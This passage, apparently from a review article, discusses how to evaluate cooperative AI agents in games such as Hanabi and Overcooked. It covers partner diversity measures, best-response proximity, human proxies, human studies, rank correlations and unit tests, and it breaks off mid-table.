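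To make the selection, *ZSC-Eval* describes each best response by how often each event occurs when it plays with its partner. It measures the similarity of two best responses by the dot product of their lists of counts, multiplying the counts event by event and adding up the results. It arranges these similarities in a matrix and calls the determinant best-response diversity. The determinant is large when the lists, treated as vectors, point in different directions, and zero when one list is a weighted sum of the others.

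Suppose pools A and B each have three partners and, for simplicity, each list of counts is scaled to length 1, so every response has a similarity of 1 with itself. The three responses in pool A are all fairly different, while the first two in pool B are nearly the same.

| Pool A | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Response 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
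| Response 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

| Pool B | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Response 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Response 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A 3 × 3 matrix of this form with off-diagonal similarities a, b and c has determinant 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

- Pool A: 1 + 2(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) − 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.896
- Pool B: 1 + 2(0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2) − 0.9604 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.038

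The near-duplicate reduces the determinant by about 96%. The average similarity would change much less. Pool B's three off-diagonal values average 0.46, but a pool in which all three were 0.46 would have a determinant of 0.56. The determinant is therefore good at detecting a partner that adds almost nothing to the pool.

There are too many subsets of 194 candidates to check them all, so *ZSC-Eval* samples subsets with probability proportional to their determinant and keeps the best one it finds. In one Overcooked kitchen, partners chosen this way used the counters more than partners chosen for the variety of their own behaviour.

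The determinant is a limited measure of a pool. It is always zero when there are more partners than types of event, so it can't rank large pools. The published formula also uses raw counts, so doubling all of one best response's counts would quadruple the determinant without making the response more distinctive. Most importantly, the measure only reflects differences in the events that someone chose to count.

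### Dividing by the best possible score

The best responses have another use in *ZSC-Eval*. Partners differ in ability, so a plain average depends mostly on results with the partners that allow high scores. The toolkit instead uses the ratio that *JaxAHT* later adopted, and calls it best-response proximity:

proximity = (tested agent's score with a partner) ÷ (best response's score with that partner)

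Suppose a capable partner X allows a score of up to 200 and a clumsy partner Y allows up to 40.

| | Partner X | Partner Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, score | 200 | 40 | |
| Agent A, score | 130 | 34 | 82 |
| Agent B, score | 180 | 22 | 101 |
| Agent A, proximity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Agent B, proximity | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 |

Agent B has the higher average score, but agent A gets closer to the best score possible with each partner. B is the better choice if the points themselves matter, as they would to a restaurant that sells the soups. Proximity is the better measure of how well an agent copes with whatever partner it gets. *ZSC-Eval* averages only the middle half of the proximity ratios.

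This way of scoring revealed a weakness in existing training methods. When *ZSC-Eval* split its partners by skill, the tested agents fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones. Training with a larger population of partners also helped less with the experts. Raw scores could hide this pattern, because an agent that coordinates poorly with an expert may still produce more soups than one that coordinates well with a beginner.

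However, proximity is only as accurate as its denominator, the best-response score, which nobody can calculate exactly in a game as large as Hanabi or Overcooked. *JaxAHT* estimates this score by training a separate agent with each test partner for 10 million time steps, then pairing every trained agent with every partner and keeping the highest score for each partner.

Some agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark still beat these estimates, although they had trained only with other partners. This is probably because a difficult partner is hard to learn from when it is the only training partner, while an agent with varied experience already has skills that carry over.

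Underestimating the best score with a partner can change which agent ranks first. If training had found a best score of only 150 with partner X, agent A's proximity with X would rise to 0.87 and agent B's to an impossible 1.20. Their averages would become 0.86 and 0.88, putting B ahead. The error inflates results with X but not those with Y, so agents that do well with X gain the most.

For its benchmark, *JaxAHT* raised each denominator to the best score that any agent had reached with that partner. This removes impossible values, but it makes the results depend on which agents have been tested so far. If a stronger agent later raises the denominators again, every earlier agent's proximity will fall even though it plays the same way. Papers that report proximity therefore need to publish the denominators too.

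### A mixed suite and its checks

*JaxAHT* combines partners from different sources so that its results don't depend on one way of making partners. It covers Hanabi, Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food together.

| Game | Hand-written partners | Partners from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | seven agents described by Walton-Rivers and colleagues, plus SmartBot | none supplied; points users to the partners on the other challenge's server |
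| Overcooked | an onion carrier, a plate carrier and a cook that does everything | agents that imitate recorded games |
| Level-Based Foraging | 12 strategies, such as taking the nearest food or waiting for the teammate to move first | an agent trained to play well while staying close to human play |

The suite also includes partners trained by ordinary self-play and by three other methods meant to produce partners that differ from one another.

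*JaxAHT* checks the quality of its partner suite using the best score anyone has reached with each partner. These scores vary widely, and some are close to the maximum, so the suite contains both easy and difficult partners.

The first check of diversity tabulates each partner's score with its own best response and with every other partner's. If each partner needs its own response, the scores on the diagonal should be the highest. They mostly are, but there are also blocks of high scores off the diagonal, especially among partners trained by the same method, so counting those partners overstates their variety.

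For the other check, on behaviour, *JaxAHT* trains a neural network to tell from the record of a game which partner and best response were playing. In one Overcooked kitchen, records from different pairs formed largely separate groups. This helps rule out the possibility that two nearly identical partners only seem to need different responses because the responses are fragile. But the records include both players' actions, so the network could have separated some pairs by quirks of the best response. A network can also detect differences that don't affect cooperation, such as where a cook stands while waiting.

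Mixing sources matters because a varied pool of one kind of partner can still miss the differences between kinds. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents designed to learn about a partner during play. The agents did moderately better with new trained partners than with families of heuristic partners, although they barely improved during play with either. A pool of only trained partners would have made the agents look better.

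*JaxAHT* is still a public, fixed suite, so methods can specialise to its partners. Its own benchmark addresses this by tuning each method on a separate set of partners that appear in neither training nor the final test. Later users will also have to avoid tuning on the test partners, which anyone can download.

### Partners that can change their minds

Almost all the partners described so far follow one convention and leave the tested agent to adjust. Human colleagues can often switch to a better method if somebody suggests one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) built test populations to cover this variety.

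The simplest of their three games lasts 20 rounds. In each round, both players choose one of eight actions and earn points only if they match. In the hardest version, each action has a different payoff. The study tests agents with three populations:

- Fixed partners always play the same action.
- Trained adaptive partners have learned to coordinate on some actions but not on all of them.
- Hand-coded adaptive partners start with a default action. If they see the tested agent play one particular alternative, they switch to it for the rest of the game.

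An agent that only copies a hand-coded partner's default will match it every time and never discover that another action offered a higher reward. Finding out requires a few rounds of deliberate mismatches, which are wasted if the partner turns out to be fixed.

The table gives the average share of the best achievable score in the version where every action has a different payoff. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with self-play partners saved at various stages of their training. The version of CoMeDi in the table learns by imitating a set of deliberately incompatible partners. ConventionPlay, the study's own method, trains with both fixed and partly adaptable partners.

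| Method | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive | Hand-coded adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 95% | 39% | 49% |
| CoMeDi, imitation version | 45% | 60% | 9% |
| ConventionPlay | 86% | 81% | 51% |

Which method looks best depends on the partner population. Fictitious Co-Play performs best of the three methods with fixed partners and worst with trained adaptive ones. CoMeDi does reasonably well with the trained adaptive partners but much worse with the hand-coded ones, even though both populations are meant to represent partners with a limited ability to adapt.

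Hand-coded partners are especially useful here as an independent check. Sriraman and colleagues made the trained adaptive partners with the same sampling procedure that ConventionPlay uses for its training partners, which may favour ConventionPlay. Its lead over Fictitious Co-Play in this game shrinks from 42 percentage points with the trained adaptive partners to 2 with the hand-coded ones. But it keeps a clear lead with hand-coded partners in the other two games, so the shared procedure can't explain the whole advantage.

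### Who chooses the variety, and whom it resembles

A generated pool still depends on its designer's choices, but these are choices about the generator rather than about each agent. Canaan and colleagues chose two measures of behaviour and a library of 135 rules. One of the measures, communicativeness, tracks how often an agent hints but not which hint it gives, so the map doesn't deliberately vary what hints mean. An agent that uses "yellow" to mean "play your second card" could appear only if the library contained a rule for it.

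*ZSC-Eval* has similar gaps. It sets the reward weights in Overcooked to zero for movement and for placing things on counters, so no partner is rewarded for preferring a certain route or hand-over spot. Such habits can still arise by chance in training, but nothing ensures that the pool covers them.

Using a language model as the partner doesn't avoid the problem either. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic teammate. The researchers didn't have to write rules for choosing actions, but they still had to pick the three personalities.

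Canaan and colleagues reply that choosing the measures leaves less room for bias than choosing each partner by hand. This is a fair point, and the choice of measures is also easier to examine. A reader can see at once that a map lacks a dimension for the meaning of hints, but would need some effort to notice the same gap in seven separate rule lists. *ZSC-Eval* concedes that its events need careful design and can't cover every situation, and suggests that language models might help to write the rewards. That might widen the range of events, but someone would still have to judge whether it was wide enough.

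The choice of rewards can also favour one of the methods being compared. The method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* trains its agent with partners made in much the same way as *ZSC-Eval*'s test partners. It came first in 48% of the toolkit's Overcooked comparisons, and the next method came first in 30%. It also came first with people in one of two kitchens, so it may simply be a good method. But its training partners still resemble the test partners, which is the same flaw that *ZSC-Eval* criticises in tests with self-play partners.

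A more basic objection is that a varied pool may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. For example, in the 2019 map, 172 of the 326 agents from the first run had a risk aversion below 0.5, so the cards they played were, on average, more likely to fail than to succeed given what they knew, whereas experienced people's risky-looking plays often succeed. None of these 172 agents averaged more than 8.77 points in self-play. For ten agents that mostly played unplayable cards, the best partner was one that rarely gave hints, apparently because this kept them from finding the wrong card to play.

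Such partners are diverse, and an equally weighted average gives them more than half the total weight. *ZSC-Eval* goes too far when it treats the variety of its partners as evidence that they approximate those in actual use. A pool that covers many behaviours is more likely to include something like the real partners, but its variety doesn't show how common each behaviour is.

The best reply is that scores from a map are easier to reweight later, because an evaluator needs to know only how often the real partners fall in each niche. Canaan and colleagues note that equal weights may be unsuitable, and suggest dropping niches whose agents play badly. A fixed pool of seven agents is much harder to reweight, because it may contain no agent similar to the real partners.

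Reweighting works only if partners in the same niche are alike in the ways that matter to the tested agent. The oracle's results support this for agents made by the same generator, because replies prepared for one run worked almost as well in another. The results don't show that the same strategy would work with a person who hints as often as a generated agent and knows as much about the cards they play. The 2020 paper doesn't establish which niches people occupy or whether its two measures capture the differences between people.

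## The case for human partners and models of human play

Reweighting a generated pool to resemble people works only if somebody has measured how people play. On a stricter view, any score with artificial partners is only a prediction of how well an agent will work with people. Testing that prediction requires games with people, or with agents that researchers have shown to behave like people.

Scores with artificial partners can be a misleading guide to performance with people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, list earlier results for agents that have played Hanabi with people. A rule-based agent called Intentional AI averages only 12.6 points in self-play but about 15 with people. The weaker agent from Hu and colleagues' test with a board game club scores almost twice as much as Intentional AI in self-play, but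 well below it with people. The order of the two agents reverses, although the exact gaps mean little because the studies had different participants and conditions.

### From recorded games to a human proxy

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced a cheaper substitute for human partners in Overcooked, called a human proxy. They recorded pairs of people playing together and used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to choose the action a person chose in the same situation. An agent trained with such a clone scored higher with real people than one trained by self-play.

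According to *ZSC-Eval*, human proxies became the most widely used test partners in Overcooked research. The original recordings of human play are still in use. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) clones its test proxies from recordings that it keeps out of training. It uses five games for each of four kitchens and three for a fifth, so each proxy reflects at most five pairs of players.

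Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, compared artificial partners with people more directly. They introduced Fictitious Co-Play and tested it against self-play, a population of agents that learn by playing with each other, and training with a human clone. They used artificial partners, which they called a "cheap proxy" for people, to choose which agents to put in a human study. These partners were a human clone, a varied set of 60 self-play agents, and a few untrained agents that act roughly at random.

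In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average score with people, as it did with all three groups of artificial partners. Scores with the artificial partners also predicted the effect of a change in the method. Removing the half-trained and untrained partners from Fictitious Co-Play's training reduced average deliveries with the clone from 10.6 to 4.7, and the score with people dropped sharply too.

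This is good evidence that artificial partners can detect large differences between agents. They were less informative about the middle of the ranking. Agents trained with a clone and agents trained in a population did not differ detectably in deliveries with people, but participants preferred the agents trained with a clone (p = 0.003).

### The agent that people didn't want to play with

Siu and colleagues found a much larger difference of this kind in Hanabi. They compared SmartBot, the strong rule-based agent that *JaxAHT* later included among its test partners, with the better of the two agents from the board game club test. Hu and colleagues had trained that agent with Other-Play, a method meant to stop agents from settling on arbitrary private conventions. Because it was designed for play with strangers, Siu and colleagues expected it to win on both score and preference.

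Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the team balanced the order across participants. After each game they rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" on a seven-point scale. At the end they compared the two agents directly.

There was no detectable difference between the agents' scores (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They also felt that they understood it better and that it understood them better, and they judged it to be the better player and to understand the game better. All seven differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

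Participants were split on the eighth question, about which agent was more mentally demanding. Their comments suggest this was partly because some found the Other-Play agent undemanding once they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

The study shows that people can strongly and consistently prefer one partner over another even when a comparison of scores finds no significant difference (p = 0.709). That p-value doesn't show that the agents score equally well, because a modest difference could easily go undetected in 174 games when scores depend heavily on the deal. The study also compared only one pair of agents, so it doesn't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general.

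### What a pool average leaves out

A pool average doesn't measure what partners think of their teammate, because rule-based and trained partners don't form opinions. A human partner's opinion can affect the score as well as the person's comfort. A person who decides that a teammate ignores hints may stop giving useful ones, while a rule-based partner will keep hinting however often its teammate wastes the information.

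People also change with practice. Participants in the Hanabi study scored higher in their second set of games than in their first (p = 0.009), regardless of which agent they played with second. A partner whose rules never change can't show whether an agent is easy to get used to.

An average over people can also hide differences between them. Siu and colleagues split their participants by self-rated experience into 19 experts and 10 novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. If experts are the first to use a new system, the average over everyone will overstate how well they receive it.

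People may also have goals other than scoring the most points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. In the paper's test kitchen, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adds onions to the pot anyway, which ruins the soup and earns nothing. A pool would reveal this problem only if its designer had thought to include a partner with that preference.

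Opinions and scores sometimes agree. In the human study in *ZSC-Eval*, participants' rankings of the agents they had played with generally matched the agents' scores. An evaluator who measures only scores may therefore miss little in one game and a great deal in another, and can't tell which without asking people.

### Five algorithms in two kitchens

*ZSC-Eval* trains its test partners with varied rewards and selects them for the variety of their best responses. It used the same human study to check these partners. The team recruited 152 people through a university and kept 145 valid records. Each participant played one-minute games with seven agents in each of two kitchens. The published comparison ranks five of the training methods by their scores with people and, separately, by their scores with three kinds of artificial partner.

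HSP is the method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. MEP resembles Fictitious Co-Play (FCP in the table) but rewards variety among the training partners. COLE keeps adding new agents to its training population. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

| Kitchen | Partners used for the ranking | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
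|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | *ZSC-Eval* partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | *ZSC-Eval* partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

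*ZSC-Eval* concludes that its results are the closest to human evaluation. Its partners do match or beat the alternatives in both kitchens, but five algorithms can't establish very much. To see why, take the formula for the correlation, where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With n = 5, the rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/20. In Coordination Ring, HSP is second and FCP third in the ranking from the *ZSC-Eval* partners, and they swap places in the ranking from people. Both ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.90.

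If the partners carried no information about the human ranking, all 120 possible orders of the five algorithms would be equally likely. One order matches the human ranking exactly, and four others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, so five orders give a correlation of 0.90 or more. Another five give −0.90 or less. The two-sided exact p-value for 0.90 is therefore 10/120, or about 0.08. The perfect match in Counter Circuit has a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.02, and the human proxies' 0.60 has a p-value of 0.35.

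The self-play algorithm also makes all the partners look better than they are. It comes last in every row, and since earlier work had already shown that self-play agents cope badly with strangers, ranking it last is an easy success. Without it, the correlations for the remaining four algorithms are as follows:

| Partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* partners | 0.80 | 1.00 |
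| Human proxies | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.40 | −0.80 |

The case against using self-play agents as test partners now looks stronger, because testing with them in Counter Circuit ranked the other four methods in nearly the opposite order from testing with people. The case for using the *ZSC-Eval* partners instead of human proxies rests on one kitchen, where testing with the proxies swapped the ranks of HSP and MEP. With only four algorithms, even a perfect match between two rankings has a p-value of 0.08.

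Ranks also omit the size of the differences between methods. If two methods score almost the same with people, their order in the human ranking is partly luck, so reversing them is not a serious error for a set of partners. Comparing the scores would show whether a reversal involved a large gap or a trivial one.

### Proxies built from 100,000 games

A clone trained on five recorded games represents people poorly, but a proxy can be trained on much more data. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built Hanabi proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games played on the website hanab.live. All the players used the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways.

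Cloning alone was not enough, even with this much data. A clone's occasional mistakes lead to situations that rarely occur in the recordings, where it makes more mistakes. When the two-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones did so in 76% and 66% of games.

The team therefore used each clone as the starting point for further training in self-play. The training minimised a combination of two quantities:

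loss = (1 − λ) × (ordinary self-play loss) + λ × (distance from the clone)

The first term falls as the agent scores more points. The second measures how far the agent's probabilities for its next action have moved from the clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the second term's weight. With λ at 0 the agent could invent private conventions, and with λ at 1 it would remain a clone. The finished proxies, two for each team size, scored zero in at most 0.34% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21.

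Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the extra training had not made the proxies less human. They first paired the proxies with the original clones. Most of these games went very well and most of the rest failed completely, which suggests that the proxies and clones shared conventions but that the clones were still fragile. This tests whether the proxies kept what the clones had learned, so it can't detect anything the clones got wrong about people.

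They then had the proxies predict people's moves in games that the clones had not trained on. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, a few percentage points below the clones' rate. Some mismatch is inevitable because a Hanabi player often has several reasonable moves.

Finally, they compared the proxies' habits with people's, using communicativeness and information per play, the two measures from the 2020 map by Canaan and colleagues. In two-player games, people averaged 0.47 for communicativeness and 0.44 for information per play. One proxy averaged 0.45 and 0.43, and the other 0.48 and 0.44. This community's average play is therefore near the centre of the map, although the averages don't show how much individual players vary. The comparison is a weak test of how closely the proxies resemble people, because neither measure captures what a hint means.

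### Restricted access and the first results

The team released 3,079 of the human games but kept the rest of the data and the proxies private. Researchers register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games on the team's server. The results go on a public leaderboard. These rules are meant to stop people from fitting their agents to the proxies through repeated attempts.

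The results suggest that this is a real danger. One baseline clones human play and then trains a best response to the clone. With the two-player proxies, it averaged 19.41 points when it learned from the released games but 22.59 when it learned from the full dataset, which is almost as high as the proxies score with each other. The table gives the main baselines' mean scores under strict scoring. The prediction loss measures how badly a method predicts people's moves, so lower is better.

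| Method | Two players | Prediction loss, two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| The proxies' own recipe, with released games only | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | not tested | 14.62 |
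| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, did best with two players. Fictitious Co-Play scored seven points lower, although it had clearly done best with people in Overcooked in 2021, so a method that works well with strangers in one game may not do so in another. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and its results are weak evidence about current models.

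The clone in the last row predicts people's moves better than any other baseline but scores worst. The prediction test uses situations that people reached by playing with each other, but in an actual game the clone soon reaches unfamiliar situations. The same problem makes the prediction test a limited check on the proxies. A tested agent that doesn't know the H-Group conventions will create situations that rarely arise between experienced players. An evaluator wants to know how people would react in those situations, but the recordings contain little evidence about this.

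The proxies also represent only strong players who share a system of conventions. The released two-player games average 23.37 points and none falls below 13, so the result may not apply to beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they say that ultimately validating the proxies still requires games with people.

### Two more comparisons with people

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports results with simulated and human partners in a more demanding version of Overcooked. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts training partners into types and updates its estimate of its current partner's type during a game. The study compares TALENTS with GAMMA, which trains with partners from a generative model, and with a plain best response to the training population.

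The table shows average scores with simulated partners in the three kitchens that the study also used with people. These agents trained with the same kind of population as the agents in the human study.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the study, 119 people each played one four-minute game with each agent in a single kitchen. After the team excluded inactive participants, about 86 remained in the score analysis, judging by the test's degrees of freedom. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents, and participants rated it above the plain best-response agent for trust and fluency.

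This result matches the simulations on the overall winner, but it doesn't test their most interesting prediction, that the plain best response would come first in Forced Coordination, where each cook can reach only part of the equipment. The study reports the human scores for all three kitchens together, and scores in the other two are about ten times as high, so a reversal in Forced Coordination would hardly affect the total. The agents also differed slightly between the two experiments, because the team slowed them to human speed for the games with people.

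Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, try to make partners more human without copying recorded games. In their task, two players land a spacecraft together, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They train partners with human limits. Each action takes effect after a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and is followed by a recovery period, and the partners cannot detect small changes in speed or tilt.

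To see whether this made the partners more like people, the team had 20 newcomers play ten solo games each. They measured 22 features of play, such as how long a player holds down each control, and compared groups using the energy distance:

distance = 2 × (average difference between groups) − (average difference within group 1) − (average difference within group 2)

The distance is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. The subtraction prevents a group from looking distant merely because its members vary. Simmons and colleagues also split the human players into random halves to measure how far apart two groups of people typically are.

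| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| One half of the people and the other | 1.19 (95% interval 0.57 to 3.03) |
| People and constrained partners | 4.12 |
| People and unconstrained partners | 7.41 |

The constrained partners resemble people more than ordinary trained agents do, but can still be told apart from them. They also vary too little in some respects. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 171 between players, while the constrained partners averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49.

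The team then tested four kinds of agent with new partners from four sources. The agents had trained with constrained partners, with a population of ordinary agents, by Fictitious Co-Play, or jointly with a single partner.

| How the agent trained | Average over all four sources | With constrained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| With constrained partners | 250.8 | 203.4 |
| With a population | 251.7 | 192.9 |
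| Fictitious Co-Play | 244.4 | 182.6 |
| Jointly with one partner | 227.7 | 173.5 |

The overall average suggests that the first three methods are about equally good. Results with the most human-like partners suggest that the first has a small lead, but its lead over population training could be chance. It was also the only method that had practised with partners of this kind. The team designed a study to test which of these forecasts holds for people. One hundred participants will play 20 games with each kind of agent, as well as games alone. The study had not taken place when the paper appeared in October 2026. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether rankings from artificial partners hold for people.

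### What human testing costs

The usual objection to human studies is that they are expensive, hard to repeat and noisy. The main burden is time. Siu and colleagues paid their participants $350 in total, but each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours over a video call. Strouse and colleagues paid an average of about $11 per person and collected 2,280 one-minute games.

Costs like these are manageable for a final comparison of a few agents, even if they rule people out as partners during development.

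Repeatability is a harder problem because a participant who has played once is no longer a newcomer, so a later study must recruit different people. A fixed proxy, like a hand-written partner, can be reused across studies, but if it models people inaccurately, the same error will affect every agent's evaluation.

Variation among people makes small human studies imprecise, and it means that "people" are not a single target population. The studies described here recruited university students and staff, online workers, board game players and department colleagues. Each group is a convenience sample, much like a pool of seven hand-written agents. A score with 29 mostly experienced Hanabi players is better evidence of performance with people than a score with Flawed and Piers, but it may still be a poor predictor of performance with beginners.

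### What a proxy would have to show

A proxy that will replace people needs to predict how well different agents do with people. The most direct test is to have a range of agents play with both people and the proxy, then check whether each agent's scores with the proxy match its scores with people. Some of the agents should play in unfamiliar ways, because a model of ordinary human play is most likely to fail with them. None of the agents should have been used to build or adjust the proxy.

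The number of agents matters as much as the number of participants. With five agents, only a perfect rank correlation reaches a two-sided p-value below 0.05, while with ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 is enough. A human study with ten agents would be larger than most of those above, but still possible, since participants don't all have to play with every agent. Few proxies have passed a test like this because human studies are expensive, which is also why proxies are attractive.

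Two groups of people won't agree perfectly either, so the proxy should be judged against how well one group's results predict another's. Simmons and colleagues do this for behaviour by splitting their human sample in half, and the same method would work equally well for scores. If the proxy predicts a new group's scores about as accurately as an earlier group of people does, it's a reasonable substitute for that task and that kind of player.

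A proxy also needs to reproduce the variation among people, not just their average behavior. Testing with a proxy that imitates the typical player might show that an agent does well on average but not that it fails with a quarter of users. Several proxies, each based on players of a different skill level or style, would be more informative than one based on all players.

Even a proxy that passed all these tests would predict only scores, so it would not have predicted the main result of the 2021 Hanabi study, which was about people's preferences. A team that cares whether people will want to use its agent still has to ask them.

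## The case against relying on one average

Even with a realistic set of partners, evaluators must still choose how to combine the scores. Critics of the pool average object that good results with easy partners can offset failures that would matter in use.

### Testing particular situations

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argued against relying on one average to evaluate agents that will work with people. Unusual situations seldom come up in a sample of ordinary games, so they barely affect the average, but an agent with many users will eventually meet them. The team first tried testing with people, but differences between players obscured the results unless the sample was huge. They then borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check that a program gives the right output for specific inputs.

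Each test places the agent in an Overcooked situation where the right behaviour is obvious, and checks whether the agent manages it within a time limit. There are three kinds:

- **State tests** involve an unusual situation in the kitchen, and the right response doesn't depend on the partner. For example, somebody has left a finished soup on a counter and the agent should deliver it.
- **Partner tests** depend on what the partner is doing now. The agent may be blocking a partner who is carrying a soup, and should move aside.
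- **Partner tests with memory** require the agent to notice a pattern over time. If the partner stands still, as a player who has left the keyboard would, the agent should take over the partner's work.

Each situation has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a trained agent can pass one version and fail another for no good reason.

Knott and colleagues trained agents in four kitchens with simulated human partners, which were either clones of recorded players or planning programs with adjustable human-like habits, such as pausing to think. They varied the number and mix of training partners, and also tried starting training games from situations sampled from human play. To compare the tests with an ordinary average, they measured each agent's mean reward with 20 other partners, ten clones and ten planners.

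| Change in training | Unit tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start from situations in human games | better in nearly every category | unchanged with clones, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | better on state tests, no better on the rest | almost the same |
| Ten clones and ten planners instead of 20 clones | about the same | clearly higher |
| 20 clones instead of one | better | better |

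The average alone is weak evidence that the mixed group of clones and planners is the best advance in the table. The 20 partners used to compute it were also half clones and half planners, and the whole gain over the clone group came from one of the four kitchens.

State tests and average rewards disagree even more for the simulated partners themselves. The best clones passed 21% of the state tests and had an average reward of 71.8, while the planners that best fitted human play passed 81% and had an average reward of 77.7.

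Knott and colleagues' tests also have limits. Somebody has to think of each situation, as with each partner in a hand-written pool. The team discarded situations where the right action was unclear, which rules out many questions of convention, such as how to respond to a Hanabi hint that means "play this" to one partner and "keep this" to another. They also did not check whether agents that pass more tests do better with people.

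### The worst partner, a low quantile and regret

An evaluator who already has a score for each partner can look for failures without writing new tests. One option is to report the lowest score. Another is a low quantile such as the 25th percentile, which with five partners is the second-lowest score. A third is regret, the shortfall from the best response:

regret(a, p) = best response's score with p − s(a, p)

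The last column below gives each agent's largest regret with any partner, so a lower figure is better.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Mean | 25th percentile | Worst partner | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 6 | | | | |
| Agent A | 20 | 19 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 13.0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9.2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent C | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 10.4 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
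| Agent D | 15 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 11.2 | 11 | 2 | 5 |

Agent A has the highest mean score, B has the highest score with its worst partner, C has the highest 25th percentile, and D has the smallest worst-case regret, so the best agent depends on the measure.

Each alternative has a weakness. Adding partners to a pool can lower the worst score but never raise it, so worst scores from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. The 25th percentile doesn't reflect how bad the results below it are, so agent C can score 1 with partner P5 and still come first. Regret doesn't penalize an agent for a partner's weakness, but it turns negative if the agent beats the estimated best response, as some agents did in the *JaxAHT* benchmark.

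*ZSC-Eval* calculates best-response proximity by averaging only the middle half of the results, which makes the score more stable but discards the lowest quarter, where the failures are. The toolkit also recommends publishing the range of the middle half, because a single score can't show how much results vary between partners, but that range leaves out the lowest quarter too.

Real agents also change rank depending on their partners. Three of the agents that Canaan and colleagues trained with a single rule-based partner in 2020 averaged at most 0.05 with either Legal Random or Flawed. With the five competent partners, they scored as follows under strict scoring.

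| Agent's training partner | IGGI | Internal | Outer | Van den Bergh | Piers | Mean of all seven |
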